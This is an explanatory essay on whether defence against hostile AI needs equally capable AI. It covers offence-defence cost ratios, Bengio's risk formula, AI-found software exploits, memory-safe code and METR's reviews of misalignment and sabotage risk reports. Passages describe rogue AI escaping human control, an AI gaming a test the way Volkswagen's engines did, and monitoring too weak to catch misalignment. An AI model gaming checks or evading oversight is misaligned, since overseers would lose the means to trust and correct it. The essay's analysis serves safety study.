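# Defensive AI against offensive AI: whether it is needed, and the danger of relying on defence to hold everywhere

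## What offence, defence and the balance between them mean for AI

Defensive AI is AI that people use to prevent, detect, stop or repair harm. Offensive AI is AI that someone uses to cause harm, or that causes harm on its own. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) classify automated hacking tools and faked video for influence campaigns as offensive applications, and fraud detection and monitoring networks for intruders as defensive ones. These labels describe how a system is used more than the system itself. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner, and specialists call such a capability dual use. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can speed the search for medicines, but Corsi and colleagues note that the same ability is also relevant to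 designing harmful biological agents.

Much of the debate about defensive AI concerns two claims. The first, made by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among others, is that society cannot protect itself from hostile advanced AI without AI of its own. The second is that it is dangerous to assume defence will win on every attack route, meaning every separate way of doing harm, from a software flaw to a pathogen. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the usual reason for the second claim as it applies to computer networks, which is that defenders must secure a vast number of possible entry points while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

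An organisation can need defensive AI and still be wrong to rely on it alone. Suppose criminals use AI to find new flaws in a hospital's software within hours of each release. Staff who check the code by hand can't keep up, so the hospital needs AI that finds and repairs flaws at the same pace. Even if that system works, the criminals could still get in through an infusion pump whose maker stopped issuing updates years ago, or by telephoning a clerk using a cloned voice.

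Someone can also hold either claim without the other. Someone who thinks that ordinary security is enough, or that governments can keep dangerous models away from attackers, will reject the claim that defence needs AI. Someone who expects defenders to prevail everywhere, or expects society to absorb the attacks that succeed, will reject the warning against relying on defence to hold everywhere. The number of successful attacks matters less if the harm is a batch of stolen card numbers than if it is an irrecoverable failure, a harm so large that society cannot repair it and learn from it.

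### Three kinds of attacker

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts the people who attack computer systems into six groups: states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated "hacktivists", thrill seekers and insiders. For the wider question of hostile AI, three kinds of attacker are enough: states; criminals and terrorists; and rogue AI, which is an AI system that pursues harmful goals outside human control. Some writers also use "rogue AI" for AI that a person has deliberately given such goals, but harm that people deliberately cause with AI is more plainly called misuse.

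Human attackers differ enormously in their resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a five-step scale for the operations that an AI company might face from people trying to steal its know-how.

| Who typically mounts the operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
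| Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| Leading state-sponsored groups | 100, in varied professions | A year | $10 million |
| The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

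A top state operation has a thousand times the budget and a hundred times the staff of a strong criminal gang. States also have assets that money does not easily buy, such as legal cover and the power to tap communications. Still, much of the difference between the rows of the table is skilled labour, which AI may make cheap. Lohn reasons that if AI with the skill of a human expert became widely available, a broader range of attackers could work at the level of today's state teams. A rogue AI does not fit neatly into the table. Its staff would be the copies of itself that it could run, and its budget would be whatever it could earn or steal.

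Attackers also differ in what they fear. A state that cripples a rival's power grid risks sanctions, a counterattack or bombing. Criminals risk arrest, and Lohn thinks even those sheltered by a foreign government hold back somewhat, because their protectors and victims will tolerate only so much. This restraint is unreliable. The self-spreading programs WannaCry and NotPetya did indiscriminate damage, and other attackers have hit hospitals and a major American fuel pipeline. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an essay about how states might restrain one another's work on artificial superintelligence, argues that powerful nations can deter each other but that nobody can robustly deter non-state groups. It is even less clear whether a rogue AI could be deterred. Deterrence requires something the attacker minds losing and a target to strike, and a program with copies on rented machines in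 several countries might have neither.

Concern for their own survival deters attackers most when a weapon spreads by itself. A government that released a contagious pathogen would risk infecting its own population. Most criminals also want to live, although some terrorists accept death or seek it. A rogue AI cannot catch a disease, but it would depend on power stations and data centres. As long as people run those, an AI that valued its own continued operation would have some reason to keep those people alive. This protection is weak because it rests on guesses about what such a system would want and how well it would plan.

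Harm may also come without any hostile party. The security technologist Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something that a system permits but its designers neither foresaw nor wanted, and he expects AI systems to hack on their own while pursuing innocent goals. *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) illustrates this with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which engineers had programmed engines to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same trick, and its operators might never learn of it. Threats and arrests would not help in such a case, so someone would have to detect the behaviour.

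### The balance as a ratio of costs

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of preventing it, for given parties and a given kind of attack. The idea comes from the study of war. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance for land warfare as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A ratio above one favours defence.

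An invented firm spends $100,000 a year protecting its payroll system, and the cheapest attack likely to succeed costs $300,000. The ratio of attack cost to protection cost is 3 to 1, in the firm's favour. A new AI tool for finding software flaws then cuts the attacker's cost to $50,000, and the ratio drops to 1 to 2. The firm spends another $20,000 on a similar tool and fixes the easy flaws, so the cheapest attack now costs $240,000 against $120,000 of protection. The ratio recovers to 2 to 1, still lower than at the start. Both sides bought much the same technology, and the ratio depended on how much it changed each side's costs.

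The ratio of attack costs to defence costs doesn't by itself show who will attack. If a company's payroll files are worth $200,000 to a gang, an attack costing $240,000 would lose money. A foreign intelligence service that would pay $2 million for the files, because a weapons engineer is on the staff, would still attack. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that any measure has to include what an operation is worth to both sides as well as what it costs them. Its test case was Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged equipment at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. According to a Harvard Belfer Center policy brief on the article, Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective, although analysts had often treated it as proof of how strong attack is online. The brief attributes attackers' apparent advantage mainly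 to their simpler goals and to poor management among defenders. If that is right, better management could reduce the advantage.

### Why there is no single balance

The ratio of attack to defence spending in the payroll example depends on who the parties are. If a hundred firms run the same software and each spends $120,000 guarding it, they spend $12 million in total, which is 50 times the cost of a single $240,000 attack that works on all of them. If the software's maker can repair the flaw once for everybody for $60,000, the attack costs four times as much as the defence.

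Slayton found that attackers' advantages shrink when the target is physical machinery instead of information. Which side gains more from AI can also depend on where the attacker is working. Lohn notes that an intruder in a network who wants to use a large AI model must either run it on the victim's computers or keep sending data to a model elsewhere, and both risk discovery. The defender can install as much computing power as the budget allows. But an attacker searching public source code for flaws works unobserved on their own computers, and the defender's advantage disappears.

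Then there is the question of what to measure, and Lohn sets out several candidates that do not agree with one another:

- **Spending.** Some analysts infer that offence has the edge online because defenders spend more. The inference is shaky, since published estimates of what an attack costs differ by a factor of a million.
- **Damage.** Cyberattacks have cost a great deal of money, but their military effects have been modest, and Russia relied mostly on conventional weapons when it invaded Ukraine.
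- **Ease.** Anyone who has to remember thirty passwords, or to work in a building cut off from the internet, is paying for the strength of attackers in inconvenience.
- **Stability.** The original question in the study of war was whether the balance tempts either side to strike.
- **Coercion.** A small country may gain influence by threatening a large one's many digital targets, even if it never carries out the threat.

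A rise in defensive budgets illustrates the trouble. By spending, it suggests that offence is gaining; if the money works and losses fall, then by damage defence is gaining. Lohn concludes that a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable to define, and that the useful question is which way AI pushes each part of the contest. After collecting nine standing arguments for a defender's advantage and nine for an attacker's, Lohn found that AI would strengthen some, weaken others and leave some alone. Corsi and colleagues reach a similar view from the side of the technology: one AI system can favour offence in one field and defence in another. The balance may also shift as both sides invest more, which is the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

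All this makes any statement that "defence wins" incomplete until somebody adds who is defending what, against whom, and by which measure.

### Hardening, detection, response and recovery

Defenders can act at four stages, which bank card fraud illustrates. Hardening is making a target more difficult to attack before an attack happens, as a chip and a PIN do for a card. Detection is noticing an attack, as when the bank's software flags a jewellery purchase in a city the cardholder has never visited. Response is stopping the attack, which the bank does by blocking the card. Recovery is repairing the harm, which the bank does by refunding the cardholder and sending a new card.

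In the hardening stage, Lohn thinks small organisations would gain the most from AI, because cheap expert-level AI could let them configure their systems as well as big companies do. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some software is free of certain flaws. Even a superhuman attacker would then have to find a weakness in the proof's assumptions, such as the assumption that the hardware is reliable. In the detection stage, human teams discard much of the data their networks produce because they can't read it all. AI can read it, but attackers can craft patterns that deceive the AI.

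Response carries more risk. Shutting down a program or wiping a computer is drastic, and an attacker can cause damage by tricking a defensive AI into doing either at the wrong moment. Recovery depends heavily on arrangements that predate AI, such as backups, manual controls and paper ballots. These limit the harm that any attack can do, including one nobody imagined, but automation can remove them. Lohn's example is a self-driving car without a steering wheel, which no passenger can take over after an attack.

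Defenders rarely rely on one barrier. Defence in depth places several imperfect protections one behind another, so an intruder may have to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then a monitor looking for odd behaviour, and a failure at any of them can end the attack. The maxim that an attacker needs only one success still holds, because the attacker needs only one route. Success on a well-defended route means beating every layer, but a badly defended route may have only one. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, let outsiders read other users' private information directly from web servers, with few further obstacles. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises a December 2025 opinion article in which Lohn warned that defence in depth may break down against attackers who use AI to adapt and to work at large scale.

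### From the study of war to AI

The political scientist Robert Jervis began the modern theory of the offence-defence balance in 1978 to explain when states that mainly want safety end up fighting. If attacking is easier than defending, each state has a reason to strike first, and weapons that one state buys for protection frighten the others. Mistaken beliefs about the balance can do as much harm as the balance itself. Before 1914, European military planners greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking. On land, the defender is traditionally thought to have the advantage, and an old rule of thumb is that an invader needs about three times the defender's force. For computer networks, the common opinion has been that the attacker has the advantage, although Lohn finds no consensus among scholars.

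Schneier (2018) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* that AI could overturn the attacker's advantage online. Computers work quickly, tirelessly and at scale, while people are better at reasoning, understanding context and telling a real attack from a false alarm. In 2018, computers already did most of what attackers needed, launching attacks in milliseconds and infecting millions of machines. Defenders still relied on people to judge what was happening and decide what to do, which was slow. If AI took over this human work, both sides would become faster, but defenders would gain more because their reliance on people was holding them back more. Schneier warned that many of the details were likely to be wrong and that AI would bring asymmetries nobody could foresee.

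The argument is weak where the essay lists finding new kinds of vulnerability among the things humans did better, because that skill was scarce for attackers as well. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find such flaws and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance, which eased that shortage for attackers too. In *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) still expected defence to gain the edge, but now "eventually, probably", and above all in systems that their makers can easily check and update, such as phones, web browsers and the big internet services. They expected that a few years of constant hacks might come first for the many cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems that are harder to check and update.

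## Why defence may need AI as capable as the attacker's

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argued for defensive AI in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an essay for the *Journal of Democracy*. He argued that governments should regulate advanced AI but that "humanity needs a Plan B", meaning safe AI that can defend people against rogue AI. He uses "rogue AI" in its broader sense, so the argument covers a terrorist's AI as well as one that nobody controls.

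### Bengio's argument for a second plan

The argument has four steps:

1. Regulation can make rogue AI much less likely but will not prevent every case.
2. The possible harm is so great that even a small remaining risk calls for a second plan.
3. Attacks by advanced AI would overwhelm today's defences, which people designed with human attackers in mind.
4. Defenders therefore need help that is also more intelligent than humans.

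The claim about regulation is a forecast of how governments and companies will behave. Bengio expects some countries to have weak rules or none. Companies and armed forces may neglect safety to keep up with rivals, and criminals will ignore the rules. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) gives some evidence for this view. The United States bars exports of the best AI chips to China, but the Chinese company Huawei has linked large numbers of weaker chips into systems that narrow the gap. Anyone can also download capable open models and adapt them. These facts show that controls don't fully stop capable AI from spreading, but controls can still be useful because even a delay gives defenders time to prepare.

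The claim about the stakes is a value judgement. Bengio writes that even "the tiniest probability" of a catastrophe such as nuclear war or human extinction is unacceptable. Taken literally, that standard would also forbid defensive AI, since Bengio accepts that nobody yet knows how to build advanced AI that is guaranteed to be safe. The argument still works if we assume only that, when the possible harm is enormous, reducing even a small probability of it is worth a lot of money and effort.

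Whether AI attacks would overwhelm existing defences is an empirical question. Bengio imagines social media accounts that study each target before trying to persuade them, and millions of computer viruses working together in ways no human team could arrange. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he adds that current computer defences are designed for one piece of malicious code carefully written by a person, rather than many different programs launched at once.

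In 2023 this was a prediction, but for software there is now good evidence of the speed and the low cost. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model picked out 40 that looked usable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them without human help. One attack took half a day and cost less than $1,000, whereas a skilled researcher has historically needed days or weeks for each flaw. There is less evidence here of superhuman intelligence, since Carlini and colleagues describe writing such attacks as mostly mechanical and say that the model combined techniques specialists already understood well.

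Bengio's FAQ also contains a formula that shows how much depends on defence. It asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a medium-sized company could afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if so, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
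- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

Suppose someone answers 60%, 50%, 40% and 80%. The middle term is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.7, and the risk is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 8.4%. If new defences raised D from 80% to 90%, the risk would halve to 4.2%. A reader who already puts D at 99% gets a risk of 0.4% and has much less reason to want a new kind of defence. Halving the chance of A would also halve the risk, so the formula gives no reason to prefer defence to prevention.

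The weakest step in the argument is the one from clever attackers to clever defenders. Bengio says only that it "seems logical" to meet an enemy smarter than humans with help that is also smarter than humans, and later aims higher, for defensive AI that surpasses the rogue AI. This is plainly right for a game such as chess, in which each side has to answer the other's moves, but a bricked-up cellar window keeps a burglar out however clever he is. The argument needs a reason to think that defending against AI is more like chess.

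### The symmetry thesis

The short online essay *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that if aligned AI is to protect humanity from existential threats indefinitely, without itself harming humanity's prospects, it needs "broadly speaking all the capabilities of the misaligned AI systems" it defends against. Existential threats here are threats of human extinction or of some comparably permanent loss. Given the same resources as the attacker, the defensive AI would have to be able to do the same damage.

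Disconnecting every computer in the world would stop computer viruses without any AI, but it doesn't count as a counterexample to the thesis because it would cripple society. A defence that works for only a few years doesn't count either. The thesis is also more about kinds of skill than levels. A defender may need more or less of each skill than the attacker has, and may need skills the attacker doesn't. Security services, for instance, have to track suspects, while terrorists do not.

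The essay then concludes that weak AI cannot defend against strong AI. This does not quite follow, because an AI with all the attacker's skills, each at a lower level, would satisfy the thesis and still be weaker. The author admits that the thesis is "not well argued for" and may be too strong, but offers three mechanisms that could make it true.

A person has to understand programming, operating systems and networks to break into a computer or to protect it. The same seems to be true of AI. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that Anthropic did not explicitly train it for this. The same improvements also made the model better at repairing flaws.

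Still, an AI can be a useful defender without having all of the attacker's skills. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding and fixing flaws but nearly always failed to exploit them. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, on a test setup without some of the browser's usual protections. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

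Defenders can often wait for an attack, learn from it and repair the flaw. But if one successful attack would be a catastrophe, they have to find the flaw before the attacker does. Both sides then have to search for weaknesses, though this does not establish how good the defender's AI has to be at searching.

Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested this with small, cheap models. Fort writes for AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools and so has an interest in showing that the most advanced models are unnecessary. The tests used flaws that Anthropic had presented as examples of what Mythos Preview could find. Fort showed eight models the faulty function from the FreeBSD operating system, and all eight spotted the flaw. Results varied on a subtler flaw that had sat in the OpenBSD system for 27 years. One small model worked out the whole problem, while another declared the code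 robust. Fort then gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and five wrongly reported a flaw at least once. A maintainer who relied on those five would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

Giving a model the right function also removes much of the search work. AISLE's follow-up, *System Over Model*, reports that a simple system using similarly small models found the FreeBSD flaw, and some new flaws, while scanning code without being told where to look.

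Epoch AI, a research organisation with no product of this kind to sell, examined the public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend on tests that mostly measure building attacks. Epoch could not tell whether the model was much better at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Organisations with access to it reported far more flaws than before, but they also spent far more on searching. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked.

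Epoch also found a reason for defenders to want a model that can build working attacks. A working attack shows that the flaw is real, so people need to spend less time checking the model's reports. The security company Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare both noted that the model could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix.

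This suggests that weaker AI can do much of the searching but will miss some of the subtler flaws. Suppose an attacker's AI could find 200 flaws in a product, and the maker's weaker AI finds and fixes 190 of them. The attacker can still find the other ten, and the gap between the two systems matters most if any of those ten could lead to an irrecoverable failure.

Attackers and defenders may need similar capabilities when they confront each other directly, even if their overall tasks differ. An occupying army and a guerrilla force fight very different wars, but both need marksmanship and coordination when their patrols meet. Similarly, if an AI intruder on a hospital network keeps changing its methods while a defensive AI tries to shut it out, each has to anticipate the other, and the less capable one will probably lose. This is the best argument for equal capability, because the defender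 has to win the exchange itself. But it applies only where such exchanges happen, and a defender can avoid some of them, for example by keeping a pump disconnected from the network so that the intruder can do little to it.

### Removing a whole class of weaknesses

The symmetry essay also gives an argument against its own thesis. An attacker has to show that at least one weakness exists, while a defender has to make sure that none does. The defender's task may be less hard than it looks, because people can establish a fact about every member of a group without examining each one. For example, we know that no even number above two is prime because all of them are divisible by two.

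A defender can similarly use a general countermeasure that rules out a whole category of attacks. The essay's example is software with a machine-checked proof that certain flaws are absent. Writing such proofs takes very different skills from hacking, so a defender who relies on them would not need the same abilities as the attacker.

Many serious software flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. The older programming languages C and C++ allow these errors, while the newer language Rust prevents most of them automatically. Google began writing new parts of Android, its phone operating system, in Rust. According to The Hacker News (2025), the number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024.

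*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2025, for the first time. Google had found one potential memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million historically in its C and C++ code. The exact ratio is uncertain, because it rests on a single flaw and because people have had more years to find flaws in the older code, but the difference is very large. Rust let Google prevent these flaws without having to find each one.

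This approach has limits. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the language normally forbids. The one flaw Google found was in unsafe code, and it would have been harmless in practice because a hardened memory manager called Scudo blocked it. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers isolated from each other, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. This flaw was also in an unsafe operation, and the model could not turn it into a working attack.

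Rust also does not prevent logic errors, such as a login page that admits the wrong person. Mythos Preview found many such errors. General countermeasures therefore leave fewer flaws for attackers and defenders to find, but the more capable side still has an advantage in finding those that remain.

### If nobody built dangerous AI

The symmetry thesis was partly a reply to people who argue that defensive AI is unnecessary because humanity can choose not to build dangerous AI. They are right that no defence is needed against an attacker that does not exist. But Bengio replies in the FAQ that people can be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken, and may not realise that a system is unsafe until they have built it. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere.

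The objection comes too late for attacks on software, because Mythos Preview already exists and one company's restraint can't keep such abilities rare for long. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was very close in these skills to an early version of Mythos Preview, though well behind the version that Anthropic gave to its partners. The objection has more force for AI that could threaten humanity's survival, because people may still have a choice.

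This concern is stronger if the symmetry thesis is true. The essay concludes that humanity would have to build aligned AI with every ability needed to cause an existential catastrophe. Each laboratory that did so could then cause the disaster it was trying to prevent. If ten laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of losing control of their system, the chance of at least one failure would be nearly 10%. Bengio wants a network of laboratories in several countries to share the work, partly so that a rogue AI from one would face equally capable AI from the others. That could limit the harm from a failure but would not make a failure less likely.

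Defence would be unnecessary only if restraint were universal and permanent, and neither seems likely. Partial restraint still helps, because it reduces how capable the defence has to be. If the most dangerous systems arrived five years later, or only a few organisations had them, people would have more time to replace old software and add other protections that do not depend on matching the attacker.

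### Defences sorted by the AI they need

Some defensive tasks need no AI, some need AI less capable than the attacker's, and some need AI about as capable. Most areas of defence include all three kinds.

| Area | No AI | Less capable AI | AI about as capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air | Filters that remove airborne germs | Planning and installing filters quickly | Designing a treatment while a new disease spreads |
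| Identity checks | Inspecting a passport in person | Flagging unusual use of an account | Recognising a skilled imitation from conversation alone |
| Patching | Installing finished updates automatically | Finding and fixing the more obvious flaws | Finding every flaw that the attacker could find |
| Real-time response | Disconnecting a machine by hand | Blocking familiar kinds of fraud | Stopping an intruder that keeps changing its methods |

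An air filter catches germ-carrying particles whether a student or a superhuman AI designed the germ. AI could help get enough filters into buildings in time, and it would not have to be the best AI in the world. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), the programmer Vitalik Buterin answers a well-known scenario in which AI advances very quickly. He argues that if the strongest AI could turn the world's forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest could fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. The argument assumes that somebody starts early enough, and filters would not stop a disease that spreads through food or touch.

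Bengio proposes in the FAQ that people should have to register in person for any internet account that lets its user act in the world. A clerk can compare a face with a passport without having to outthink an AI. The check is less useful if the AI pays someone to register, and Bengio also warns in the FAQ that criminals might carry out well-paid tasks without knowing that their employer was an AI. An online check is harder to do without AI, because the clerk would be judging a voice or video that the attacker's AI may have made.

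Patching is a simple defence that can stop even a very capable attack. When a software maker publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and then attack everyone who has not installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview can turn newly disclosed flaws into working attacks in hours instead of weeks. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to install updates faster and to automate this wherever they can. A computer that installs the repair within an hour is safe from that flaw, even if the attacker has much better AI than the computer's owner. However, the software maker may still need advanced AI to find the flaw.

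Real-time response usually needs AI because people are too slow, but the AI can be quite limited. Nouri points out that banks already use models that flag suspicious payments within milliseconds, and that email companies use similar ones against fraudulent messages. Such a model learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual. Nouri would extend the method to power grids, where a model could detect an abnormal voltage before it damages equipment. Each of these systems can do only one job, and a general-purpose AI would surpass it at almost everything else. They become unreliable when an attacker is patient enough to learn and imitate normal activity.

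Defenders therefore need AI as capable as the attacker's for some tasks but not for others. The need is most plausible when a defender has to respond to an opponent that adapts, or has to find every serious flaw in a system that nobody can rebuild in time. It does not apply to filters, promptly installed updates and other measures that work regardless of how clever the attacker is. Many more tasks require AI of some kind, including most of those with too much data or too little time for human staff.

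Defenders have some control over how many of the most demanding tasks they face. A hospital with manual controls on its infusion pumps can keep them running without an AI that can beat every intruder. It may need such an AI if it connects the pumps to its network and removes the manual controls.

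## Whether a defensive AI can be trusted and allowed to act

An AI that could beat a rogue AI in a direct contest could also do much of the same damage. The case for defensive AI is therefore partly circular, because people who want a powerful AI to protect them from powerful AI they can't trust also need a reason to trust the defensive AI.

A defensive AI could fail the people it protects by going rogue and pursuing goals its makers never intended. Its operators could also capture it and use it to serve themselves instead of the public. Or an outsider could subvert it, for instance by planting false evidence that a harmless machine is under attack. Subversion is a serious worry because a defender needs wide access to do its job. An AI that guards a hospital's network may have permission to read all the traffic and shut down any machine, so whoever controls the AI also controls the network.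 The same dangers apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Joint guidance from the Australian intelligence agency ASD and its partners covers both attacks on these agents and the agents' own behaviour.

Alignment would keep the AI from going rogue, but it would not stop the operators from misusing it. An aligned AI reliably pursues what its legitimate operators intend, and a general planning a coup may be a legitimate operator until the day of the coup. Developers could train the AI to refuse some orders, but an AI that refuses orders is also harder to correct when its own judgement is wrong. Preventing such misuse therefore depends heavily on laws and institutions that keep power from concentrating in a few hands.

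Whether a defensive AI reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on how well aligned it is. In the earlier example based on Bengio's formula, better defences cut that risk from 8.4% to 4.2%. Suppose those defences consist of a powerful AI that has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. The total risk is then about 5.2%, and the AI is still worth building. If that chance is 5%, the total is about 9%, which is worse than having no new defence. The decision to build the AI therefore depends on an estimate of that chance and on how far anyone can trust the estimate.

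The circularity matters much less for limited systems, because a model that can only flag suspicious payments can't take over anything, however badly its training went. The circularity matters most for tasks where the defender has to be about as capable as the attacker.

### How well developers can check alignment

Outsiders have recently begun to check what AI companies say about the alignment of their models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally.

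In August 2026 Anthropic published a longer risk report, covering the period up to mid-July. The company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence might still support the older rating. METR examined this part of the report in October 2026, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

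This is reassuring about mid-2026 models but not about defensive AI in general. A defender that has to match a powerful rogue AI cannot also be too weak to be dangerous, so its safety would have to come from alignment and safeguards. METR had less confidence in those. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

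Jack Lindsey of Anthropic described a related problem with training in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of the company's model, Claude, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. Some of its tools translate a model's internal activity into text and already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but Lindsey warns that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

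Poor generalisation is a particular problem for a defensive AI because its most important work would come in a situation nobody has seen before. Suppose a company uses thousands of exercises with office files to train an AI to ask permission before it deletes anything, and the AI behaves perfectly in every test. The first large attack by a rogue AI would look nothing like those exercises, and nobody can safely stage a full rehearsal, so the company would have little evidence about whether its AI would still ask before wiping a server that other people depend on.

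These findings concern general-purpose models from one company, and "often" means that some training may carry over. They show that developers can't yet demonstrate alignment well enough to justify giving a very capable AI wide powers to act without supervision, not that the models are misaligned. A cautious organisation can still use AI whose alignment is uncertain if it limits what the AI can do, but each limit removes some of the speed or power that made the AI attractive as a defender.

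### Why attackers can use AI more freely

Even a perfectly aligned AI can make mistakes, and mistakes do more harm to defenders than to attackers. Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this argument in September 2026 in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*. He begins with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that the attacker's problems are all technical and the defender's are all political.

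In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) recounts the argument that attackers' questions, such as whether a piece of attack code works and how to avoid detection, have clear answers. The code works or it doesn't, and malicious software sends a signal back once it has reached its target. AI is good at such tasks because it can try something, see whether it worked and try again.

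Defence has no clear signal of success. If a company changes its firewall and nobody breaks in that month, the change may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The company also has to make changes to systems it is using, so a repair might cut off everyone who works from home, or a new firewall rule might stop the warehouse from taking orders. Chismon remarks that some board members would find a defensive mistake that takes down the company's computers about as bad as an attack, except that they can reprimand whoever made it. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

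An error rate that is fine for one side can thus be intolerable for the other. If an attacker's AI succeeds in only 5% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A defender's AI that gets 95% of its changes right would still break something about five times in every 100 changes.

Defensive software can cause large-scale damage even when no rogue AI is involved. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate and grounded flights around the world. The software could do this because it had deep access to each machine, which it needed to catch intruders.

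Much of what holds defenders back has little to do with technology. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, applies Chismon's argument to small businesses, which often struggle to find the money to replace an old server or a time to switch systems off for updates. A business has to pay for defence alongside many other things, while attackers can concentrate on attacking. Even with an AI product, someone still has to approve the spending. But Heaton, who advises such businesses professionally, also notes that a director can approve an update or the replacement of an old system in an afternoon. If so, part of the attackers' advantage comes from slow decisions, and organisations could reduce it without new technology.

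Chismon's contrast between attack and defence is too sharp for some kinds of work. A software maker that searches its own code for flaws gets the same clear signal as an attacker, because a test attack either works or fails. After repairing a flaw, the maker can confirm that it is gone by running the attack again. To check that the repair hasn't broken anything else, the maker can try it on a copy of the system before anyone relies on it. Large technology companies do this routinely, but a small hospital may have no copy to test on.

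It is unclear whether attackers have used their advantage. Chismon expects attacks that use AI to grow as automated defences struggle to keep up. Martin notes that software makers had been publishing fixes at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, the fixes may be working, or successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

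### The arithmetic of false alarms

A small error rate causes a lot of trouble in attack detection. Suppose a company's network records a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and ten of them are attacks. The company buys a detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of attacks and 99.9% of harmless events.

The detector will catch practically all ten attacks. It will also wrongly flag 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless events, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of the day's roughly 1,010 alarms are real, even though the detector classifies nearly every event correctly, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. Anyone trying to pick out a few rogue systems among millions of ordinary AI agents would face the same difficulty.

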